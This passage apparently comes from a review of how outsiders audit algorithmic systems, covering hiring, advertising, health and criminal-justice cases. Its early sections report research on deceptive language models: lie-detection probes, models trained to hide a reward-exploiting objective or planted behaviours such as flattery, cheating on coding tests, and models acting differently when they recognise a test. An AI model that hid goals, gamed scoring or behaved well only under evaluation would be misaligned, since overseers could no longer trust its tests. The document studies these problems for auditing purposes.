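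The choice of generator may explain the disagreement. The fairness measures in both studies depend only on how many people in each group received each prediction and had each outcome, so a generator that reproduces those counts will preserve the gap, while others can lose it. But an organisation willing to disclose those counts could publish them with noise added, and the auditor would not have to trust a generator. Yuan and Wang also have a different use in mind, in which the auditor receives the real records, generates synthetic ones and discards the originals. That limits the damage from a later data breach, but does not help an auditor if the company refuses to share its records.

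### Trading access against data and computing power

An auditor who cannot get deeper access might be able to compensate with more queries or computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it had, and how many adjustable parameters it had, which served as a proxy for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times. If two combinations gave equally good audits, an auditor and a company could in theory bargain over which to use.

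For the fairness task, the researchers built 1,650 small classifiers on invented data with five input features each. The probe had to estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and seeing more of the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information and the auditor mainly needs more of them.

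This result supports Cen and Alur, but the task was well suited to queries. A real hiring tool is likely to have far more than five features. The probes also learned from 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps the researchers had already measured, which no working auditor has. Above all, the probes only had to estimate the size of the gap. Finding its cause might well take more access, but neither Goyal and colleagues nor Zaccour and colleagues tested that.

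Queries were much less useful in another task, also with small classifiers on invented data, where a simulated developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. Outputs alone did not reveal these substitutions, but access to the model's internals helped. An auditor who relies on queries therefore has to trust the developer to pass on the model's real responses.

The third task used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. Its score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a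 random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

With 100 transcripts and one internal layer of the language model, the probes scored 0.92 on average. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers they scored 0.90, so thirty times as much data did not quite replace the layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer they scored 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing. The trade-off between data and layers depended on the model. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, where more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule about access that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another.

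Those scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. On other kinds, such as denying knowledge of a subject to a user who has stated a harmful purpose, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. When the lie was to choose a different answer under pressure, probes on two of the models did no better than guessing, and deeper access lowered the scores. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive. Outside the laboratory, an auditor would rarely know in advance which kind of lie to look for, or have labelled examples of it.

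### Searching for hidden faults

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set a harder problem than the tasks so far, because the auditors were not told what to measure. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its answers are scored, trained it to conceal this objective, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. This is the most direct support for Casper and colleagues' position, but it rests on one query-only team, whose failure could reflect skill or luck. The game also does not show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

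Sheshadri and colleagues ran a similar exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 versions of the language model Llama. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and further training had made it less likely to confess. The agent questioned each model using a given set of tools and then made ten guesses about the behaviour.

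With ordinary chat, the agent guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box tool that used another AI model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue. Tools that read or altered the target's activations did worse. One of them, meant to make the target more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. With this tool, target models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

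Internal access may still be useful despite these results. On one group of models, a tool that turns activations into readable topics raised the number of runs that detected a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to act on the evidence its tools produced, so a more capable investigator might gain more from them. The agent also never saw the training data, unlike the successful teams in the auditing game. The best black-box tools needed more than a chat window, because they made the target continue raw text or begin a reply with words the agent had chosen. A company may not offer the public either option. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

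Queries can work very well when the auditor knows what kind of fault to expect. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict how patients would fare after a stroke and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, while others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or made predictions that jumped at an arbitrary cut-off. An AI auditor that could only query the models found the flaw in 23 of the 24, with the same result in all three runs on each model. When the auditor also received the weights of two unflawed networks, it described them hardly any better than it had with queries alone.

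However, the instructions had named the three kinds of problem, and a simple script written to look for them found all 24 flaws. The AI auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of these described something real but small, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. In 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, the auditor still reported at least one problem. An evaluator can check such reports with further queries, without patient outcomes, but would have to do so before publishing them. As at Alder and Birch, queries showed what the models did but not why.

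All these researchers knew the right answers and could mark the auditors' work. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied a case in which nobody knows the right answers. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents test scenarios for another, the target, and had a panel of other models score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. They varied the background material they gave the auditing model rather than its access to the target.

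When the auditing model received records of the target's behaviour on an earlier, related test, scores for cheating on impossible coding tasks rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. When it received real software code as inspiration for its scenarios, cheating scores fell in two pairings, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on scores for flattering users or obeying harmful instructions. Most of the rise in cheating scores also appeared when the auditing model received a short summary of the earlier test instead of the records, so it seems to have benefited mainly from a hint about what to look for.

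Casper and colleagues expect a developer's internal test results to help auditors design better tests. Slater and colleagues' experiment suggests that such material can greatly change what an auditor reports. But nobody knows how often these models cheat in ordinary use, so a higher score could mean the auditor searched more effectively or set up a more contrived situation.

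## Tests of deployed systems without the company's help

External evaluators can test a deployed system without the company's permission, using the same access as anyone who buys an advertisement or types a question into a chatbot. The company therefore does not choose what they test. But unlike most of the researchers in the previous section, they usually have no known answer to check their findings against, and the system may change before the study ends.

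### What each method sees and misses

| Method | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator misses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct queries: send inputs to the product, or to its API (the channel through which other software uses it) | Responses to any input the evaluator chooses | Failures on inputs nobody tried; how often real users meet a failure |
| Paired inputs: send two inputs that differ only in a name or trait | Whether the trait changes the output | Which component responded to the trait, and why |
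| Scraping: collect web pages with a program | Large numbers of real listings, prices or posts | Most of what the site shows only to particular users |
| Fake accounts: create users with chosen traits | How the system treats profiles that differ in one trait | The effect of a real person's history and contacts |
| Data donation: ask users to hand over their own records | What real people received, sometimes over years | People who did not volunteer; anything the company leaves out of the records |
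| Browser extensions: ask volunteers to install software that records what they see | Personalised pages as they appeared | Phone apps; people who did not volunteer; why an item appeared |

Evaluators who make up inputs or create fake users control what varies, so they can test for causes, but those inputs and users may not resemble real ones. Scraping, data donations and browser extensions capture real use, in which many things vary at once. If a woman sees fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs than her brother, the cause could be her sex, or it could be a difference in age, browsing history or time spent online.

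Even a controlled comparison may not show why a system treats groups differently. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney searched Google for names given mostly to Black babies and names given mostly to white babies, and found that ads suggesting an arrest record appeared at different rates for the two sets. Datta and colleagues later found that setting a Google account's gender to female reduced the number of ads for high-paying jobs it received. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, point out that neither study could separate the effect of Google's algorithm from other influences, such as competition between advertisers. They avoided fake accounts in their own work because these take a lot of labour and most platforms forbid them. Like scraping, using fake accounts can also expose an evaluator to legal claims.

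### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known test by direct queries is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It examined software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that labelled photographs of faces "male" or "female", and tested whether it worked equally well for people with lighter and darker skin. The products have long since changed.

Researchers could not answer this with the photo collections they normally used for such tests. In one of them, Adience, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A classifier could misclassify all of those women and still be 95.6% accurate.

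Buolamwini and Gebru built a collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The portraits were public, and their poses and lighting varied little. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale. The researchers used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. They labelled each person's gender from names, titles and appearance, which gave them a known answer to check each result against. Evaluators of hiring tools almost never have one.

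Darker-skinned women had the highest error rates, up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 95% confidence interval for the 34.7% rate is roughly 29% to 40%, and chance cannot explain the gap.

The queries did not show what caused the gap. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two commercial image generators, attributes it to unbalanced training data and poor evaluation practices. That is plausible, given how few darker-skinned women the standard test collections contained, but confirming it would require access to the companies' training data. Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings may also contribute, because they suit lighter skin and so make some photographs of darker faces poor before any software analyses them.

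In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the three companies' products again in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate by 5.7 to 8.3 points. They also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the product from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%.

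This contrast suggests that publicity made the difference, although the follow-up has no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos to show how fast they were improving. The three named companies may also have tuned their products to the test, in which case the new error rates would understate the products' errors on other faces.

According to *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), one of the three companies later announced that it would stop developing AI that analyses faces, and another that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments. The paper credits Gender Shades, along with the press coverage and calls for action that followed, with contributing to these changes.

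### Tracing skewed advertising to the platform

Advertising on a social network has two stages. The advertiser writes an ad and chooses the audience that may see it, and then the platform decides which members of that audience do see it. In 2016 ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities", which showed that the first stage allowed open discrimination. Researchers knew much less about the second stage, ad delivery. When the US housing department sued Facebook, partly over ad delivery, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system played a role in discrimination.

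In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested Facebook's ad delivery as ordinary customers, spending over $8,500 on hundreds of ads. They gave each set of ads the same target audience and tracked who was shown them. The people shown their ads for lumber jobs were 90% male and 72% white. Those shown ads for supermarket cashier jobs were 85% female, and those shown ads for taxi jobs were 75% Black.

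They then looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time. When only the budget changed, the same ad's audience was over 55% men at a very low budget and under 45% men at a high one. This fits the idea that other advertisers bid more for women, so an ad with a low budget loses those auctions. The image had a larger effect than the budget. An ad with text of stereotypical interest to men went mainly to women if its image was of stereotypical interest to women.

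Users might have caused this skew by clicking on some pictures more than others. To test that, Ali and colleagues made the pictures over 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image data. Delivery still differed according to the hidden picture, so the researchers could infer, without seeing any code, that Facebook's software had probably caused part of the skew by classifying the images and predicting who would want to see them.

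Facebook could still have argued that more men than women are qualified for lumber work, and that its system merely took this into account. US employment law allows some preferences based on genuine job requirements. Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 study to test this defence. They advertised pairs of real jobs that required similar qualifications but had different workforces:

| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
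|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over 50% of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealers | Reeds Jewelers: women hold 62% of sales jobs at jewellers |

The two ads in a pair ran at the same time, for the same audience and with the same budget. If more men were online that day, or a rival advertiser was bidding heavily for women, that would affect both ads. People in the audience were also about equally qualified for either job. If one ad still reached a larger share of women, the most likely explanation was the platform's prediction of who would respond to it.

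Unlike Facebook, LinkedIn does not report the gender of an ad's recipients, so Imana and colleagues had to infer it from the recipients' location, which LinkedIn does report. They used North Carolina's public voter records to build an audience of men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half, so any impression (one showing of an ad) in the first half must have gone to a man.

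All nine trials on Facebook showed a significant skew in the direction of the existing workforce, while eight of the nine on LinkedIn showed no significant skew. The LinkedIn trials were small, however, and could have missed a modest skew. For one audience, the researchers could classify the recipients of 900 impressions, and women received 49.2% of those for Domino's and 54.5% of those for Instacart. That gap of 5.3 points is not significant (z is about 1.6), but the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap was at least about nine points. LinkedIn also hides the location when a county has very few recipients, which removed between 31% and 44% of the impressions for that audience.

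The researchers also tested whether the advertiser's goal explained the skew on Facebook. They had first asked Facebook to find people likely to apply, so the company could have argued that it was only doing what the advertiser wanted. When they asked it to show the ad to as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine trials. The advertiser's goal therefore seems to have increased the skew without being its only source.

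The experiment narrows the cause to Facebook's delivery system but not to any part of it. The system may have learned from past clicks on these companies' ads, from the logos or from something else. The argument also depends on the judgement that the paired jobs need the same qualifications. Since outsiders cannot see users' profiles, the study could not measure whether qualified women saw fewer job ads than equally qualified men. The statistical test also assumes that impressions are independent, which would be false if the same people received an ad repeatedly, and only Facebook can check whether they did.

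*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) adapted the design to race by pairing public colleges with private ones that had faced legal scrutiny. One pair was Colorado State University, where 7% of students are Black, and DeVry University, where 26% are. The study found racial skew in the delivery of education ads, adding to the evidence on job and housing ads.

### Testing the remedy

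Outside findings on ad delivery helped change Facebook's ad system. In June 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a US Justice Department case that had begun with a complaint by the housing department. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing ads and later extended it to job and credit ads. Under the Justice Department's agreement on compliance targets, court oversight was to run until June 27, 2026.

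The system compares two distributions. One is the share of all recent ad impressions that each group in the eligible audience received, and the other is the share of this particular ad's impressions that went to each group. Variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions but the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, then

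variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men. The system corrects a gap by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for particular users. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 81% must have a racial variance below 10%.

The reviewer that checks compliance is a second-party auditor, since Meta proposes and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies and runs no test ads to check them. In December 2023 the department released the reviewer's second report, which, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), verified that the system met the agreed standards.

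In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran their own test of Meta's mitigation system. They placed each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once without the label. The 36 pairs cost $20 an ad, or about $1,440 in all. In all 18 pairs used to measure race, racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

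That result is weaker than it looks. Outsiders cannot see the eligible distribution, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery of ads with the system turned on. The delivery of those ads was bound to be fairly close to its own average. The comparison shows that the system shifts delivery and makes it more uniform, but not that it brings delivery closer to the actual eligible distribution.

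The findings on cost do not depend on this estimate. With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a given number of people cost 12.0% more. In four of six comparisons using an ad for a hair product, both groups saw the ad less, so delivery became more equal partly because fewer people saw the ad. The reviewer receives no data on costs, so could not have found this.

The researchers also labelled the hair-product ad as a job ad and as a credit ad. Black users made up 60–65% of its audience without the system, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the job or credit label. The voluntary extension to jobs and credit therefore seems to do much less than the version the settlement requires, although this comparison used one ad and three audiences.

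Imana and colleagues found gaps in the settlement without running any ads. The settlement counts impressions, so a platform could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman and record a gender variance of zero. The settlement also gives small and large ads equal weight. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the racial target while leaving most impressions uncorrected.

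This is the strongest case for outside testing. Evaluators who needed no one's permission found a disparity that Meta disputed, traced it to Meta's own system and contributed to a legally binding change. Others then found drawbacks to that change that the official reviewer could not detect. However, Meta built its new system under a legal settlement, which outside evaluators cannot impose.

### Language models and other moving targets

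Evaluators test language models and image generators with the same methods. They can ask a chatbot to assess two CVs that differ only in the name. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* gave Google's and OpenAI's image generators neutral prompts and measured gender and skin-tone bias in the images. For several reasons, such findings may not reflect what users get.

The version of a system that evaluators test often differs from the one the public uses. Many evaluators use an API so that a program can send thousands of queries. A consumer app may add hidden instructions, the user's saved history, web search and filters, and may switch between models from one question to the next. An image product may also rewrite the user's prompt before generating the image. If the pictures show mostly men, the evaluator cannot tell whether the image model or the rewriting step is responsible.

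People also use the same model for very different things. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of teachers writing lesson plans and programmers writing software. A failure rate averaged over all uses may be accurate for neither group.

Companies also update their products, often without outsiders knowing what has changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company adjusts its model or the software around it and as users change their behaviour. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, withdraw it automatically when those conditions lapse, and monitor API behaviour continuously alongside deeper periodic assessments. Evaluators with only public access can rerun their own tests, but they can rarely learn from public information exactly how a company ran its tests or whether it withheld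 bad results.

The follow-up to Gender Shades is an early measurement of how much an API can change over time. On the same photographs, one company's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 30.4 percentage points between the two audits, so the first result for that product was badly out of date by August 2018. Raji and Buolamwini had measurements from only two dates, so they could show how much the products had changed but not which internal changes were responsible.

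An update partway through a study can produce a false disparity. Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot all the CVs with men's names on Monday and all those with women's names on Thursday, and the company replaces the model on Wednesday. The evaluator could then mistake a difference between the two models for a difference in how the chatbot treats men and women. Alternating men's and women's names avoids this problem, as running both job ads at the same time did on Facebook.

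Language models can also give different answers to the same question, because they usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot recommends a certain applicant 60% of the time, whatever the name on the CV. If an evaluator submits the CV once under each of two names, the answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), although the name has no effect. A single pair of differing answers is therefore very little evidence of bias. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a difference between recommendation rates of 60% and 50% would take about 384 runs under each name, and the result would apply only to that CV.

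Usage limits also slow the work. At 100 messages a day, those 768 runs would take nearly eight days, and the company could update the system in that time. Testing through an API is usually faster, but it doesn't test the consumer product.

A system may also behave differently when someone tests it, and if it behaves better, it will look safer than it is. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. A language model can recognise a test without being programmed to do so. Its training text includes descriptions of tests, and evaluators' prompts often look unlike ordinary requests, with invented companies or an improbably convenient chance to misbehave.

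Pairing the inputs does not fully solve this. Two CVs that differ only in the name are a well-known test for discrimination, so receiving both in one conversation gives a model strong evidence that it is being tested. Evaluators can send the CVs in separate sessions, vary the wording and use requests that real users have donated. The Facebook studies had an advantage because the researchers bought real ads for real jobs, as other customers do.

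### Systems built from several suppliers' parts

Suppose an employer buys its screening tool from a vendor, which uses one company's software to extract text from CVs and another company's language model to score them. No single party can show how the whole system reached a decision. The model's developer knows how it trained the model but may not know that anyone uses it for hiring. The vendor knows what instructions it gives the model, and the employer knows whom it hired.

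Testing each part of a system separately does not establish that the whole system is fair. Dwork and Ilvento demonstrated that fair components can combine into an unfair system, as Imana and colleagues note. For example, if a filter passes women at 0.85 times the rate of men, and a model then advances the remaining women at 0.85 times the rate of the remaining men, each stage is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The combined impact ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which is below the threshold.

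An outsider who submits paired CVs to the finished tool tests all the parts together and could catch a problem that none of the suppliers would see. Finding the part at fault is harder, but the evaluator could send the same CVs directly to the language model through its API. If changing the name also changes the model's score, the model is a likely source of the problem. If it does not, the cause might be the vendor's instructions, the text extraction or an older version of the model, none of which the evaluator can see.

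People with more access have trouble too. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 audit documents after a literature search that ended in November 2024. About a quarter discussed the involvement of outside vendors, and fewer than 30% covered general-purpose or generative systems. Those that did usually treated the developer's model and the customer's use of it as separate risks. Model developers and the companies that build on their models rarely worked together to trace the whole chain from model to use. In an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, dependence on vendors limited what both the auditors and the company could examine.

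A company that builds on someone else's model may not control whether its own product keeps working. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. Belo's only recourse was an online form. They also cite a study by Hopkins and colleagues that models AI supply chains as networks and calculates how one supplier's change affects the products built on it. To apply this method to a real product, an evaluator would first need to know the product's suppliers.

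## Studies that obtained internal records

Imana and colleagues traced skewed advertising to Facebook's delivery system but could not identify which part of it was responsible. To find the cause, an evaluator needs records from the deployed system, such as its scores, the data used to produce them and what later happened to the people it scored. A few research teams have obtained such records from a developer's customer, through a public records law or from the company itself. How much they could explain depended more on what the records contained than on how many there were.

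### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide who should get them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used algorithm with records from a large academic hospital that ran it. They signed no confidentiality agreements and contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the study named neither the product nor its developer, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the seller as Optum.

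The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They included the insurance claims that the algorithm used, its risk scores, and the patients' later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The researchers also knew what quantity the developers had trained the algorithm to predict. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

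Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

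The gap arose because the algorithm predicted medical costs. It did not use race, and it predicted the next year's costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients had annual costs $1,801 lower than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a low score could reflect low spending rather than good health. An evaluator who had received only scores and costs would have found the algorithm well calibrated and might have cleared it.

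Obermeyer and colleagues tested this explanation by training three models on the hospital's data that differed only in their targets. Among the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a mixture of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

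The researchers also found from the records that doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias when deciding whom to enroll. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level had been chosen.

The researchers did not have the national data the company had used to train its algorithm, and they could not establish why Black patients cost less. They suggest barriers such as transport and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. But the developer could reduce the bias without knowing which of these mattered most, because it could change what the algorithm predicted.

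### Public records without the model

In 2016, ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, without a partner inside an organisation that used it. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the newsroom chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. Reporters matched these by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

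The developer, Northpointe, told ProPublica the basics of its formula but kept the specific calculations secret. Each score was based on 137 questions, such as whether a parent had been imprisoned. None of the questions was about race, and the reporters did not have most of the answers.

Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Northpointe defended the score as calibrated, and 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score were indeed rearrested.

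Both sets of figures are correct, and a formula connects them. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested, and PPV the share of people flagged as risky who are rearrested. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending, so the odds of reoffending were 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. Even with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) cites proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues that a score cannot meet several popular fairness goals at once.

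The formula also depends on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in p comes from policing.

Another dispute is whether the score itself depends on race. ProPublica used regression to compare defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) doubted this finding in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* because of the way COMPAS uses age.

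Northpointe's documentation describes the COMPAS score as a weighted sum in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belong to people with no criminal history, should fall along a straight line. Rudin and colleagues plotted these scores and found that they fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33 but by only 0.021 after 50. ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age bands, which could miss much of this pattern. If Black defendants were younger on average, an age effect could then look like an effect of race. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race.

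But they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and substance abuse, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their reconstruction. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used methods designed to separate cause from correlation and reached the opposite conclusion, that race raises COMPAS scores. They also found that common prediction models amplify the racial bias already in the data. They describe ProPublica's data as the set on which COMPAS was trained, but it contains people whom COMPAS had already scored. The finding about amplification therefore applies to models fitted to those records and may not apply to Northpointe's own model.

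Ten years after ProPublica's investigation, researchers still disagree about what the same public records show. Northpointe's formula and the defendants' answers would reveal how the score is calculated and whether it relies on proxies for race, but they would not settle which measure of fairness a court should prefer.

### A hospital tests its supplier's model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, offers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan Medical School tested the model on patients at their own hospital. The hospital, as a customer, held both the model's scores and the patients' charts, so the researchers could compare them without Epic's help.

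Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. MedCity News (2021) reported that it also raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients. In the study, the probability that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The MedCity News article misread the 0.63 as meaning that the model classified 63% of patients correctly.

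Much of the disagreement was about which patients counted as having sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. As with the health-risk algorithm, the developer had used payment data as a proxy for a medical condition, and the researchers could use the charts instead.

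Epic disputed the study. Because the model was proprietary, the researchers could measure its failures more easily than they could explain them. The results came from a single hospital and may not apply to other hospitals, but those that use the model can run the same check on their own patients.

### Four million job applications

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records directly from the vendor Pymetrics. The records cover 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

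Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

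Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, the group with the highest rate. The impact ratio was 0.525/0.583, or about 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Pymetrics staff had earlier published a pooled analysis that also found no cause for concern. But the US guidelines call for assessing each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues did that.

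The researchers excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, which left 772 positions for the analysis of Black applicants. At 136 of these, or 17.6%, the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because they had run hundreds of tests, they then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged positions to 5%. That left 82 positions, or 10.6%. For Asian applicants, the correction reduced the number of flagged positions from 75 to 47 out of 883, or from 8.5% to 5.3%.

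The 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Two summaries, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) and Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*, mistakenly give 26% as the share of applicants rather than applications.

The flagged positions received about 490 applications each from Black applicants, roughly three times as many as the other positions tested. The method partly explains this difference, since it probably missed real disparities at some positions with few applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

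### How pooling hides a disparity

In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana explains the difference between the two analyses with a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose that each job has 100 Black and 100 white applicants:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
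| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625, for white applicants |
| Finance | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.625, for Black applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figures show no disparity. A Black applicant turned down for the finance job gains nothing from the warehouse's preference for other Black applicants.

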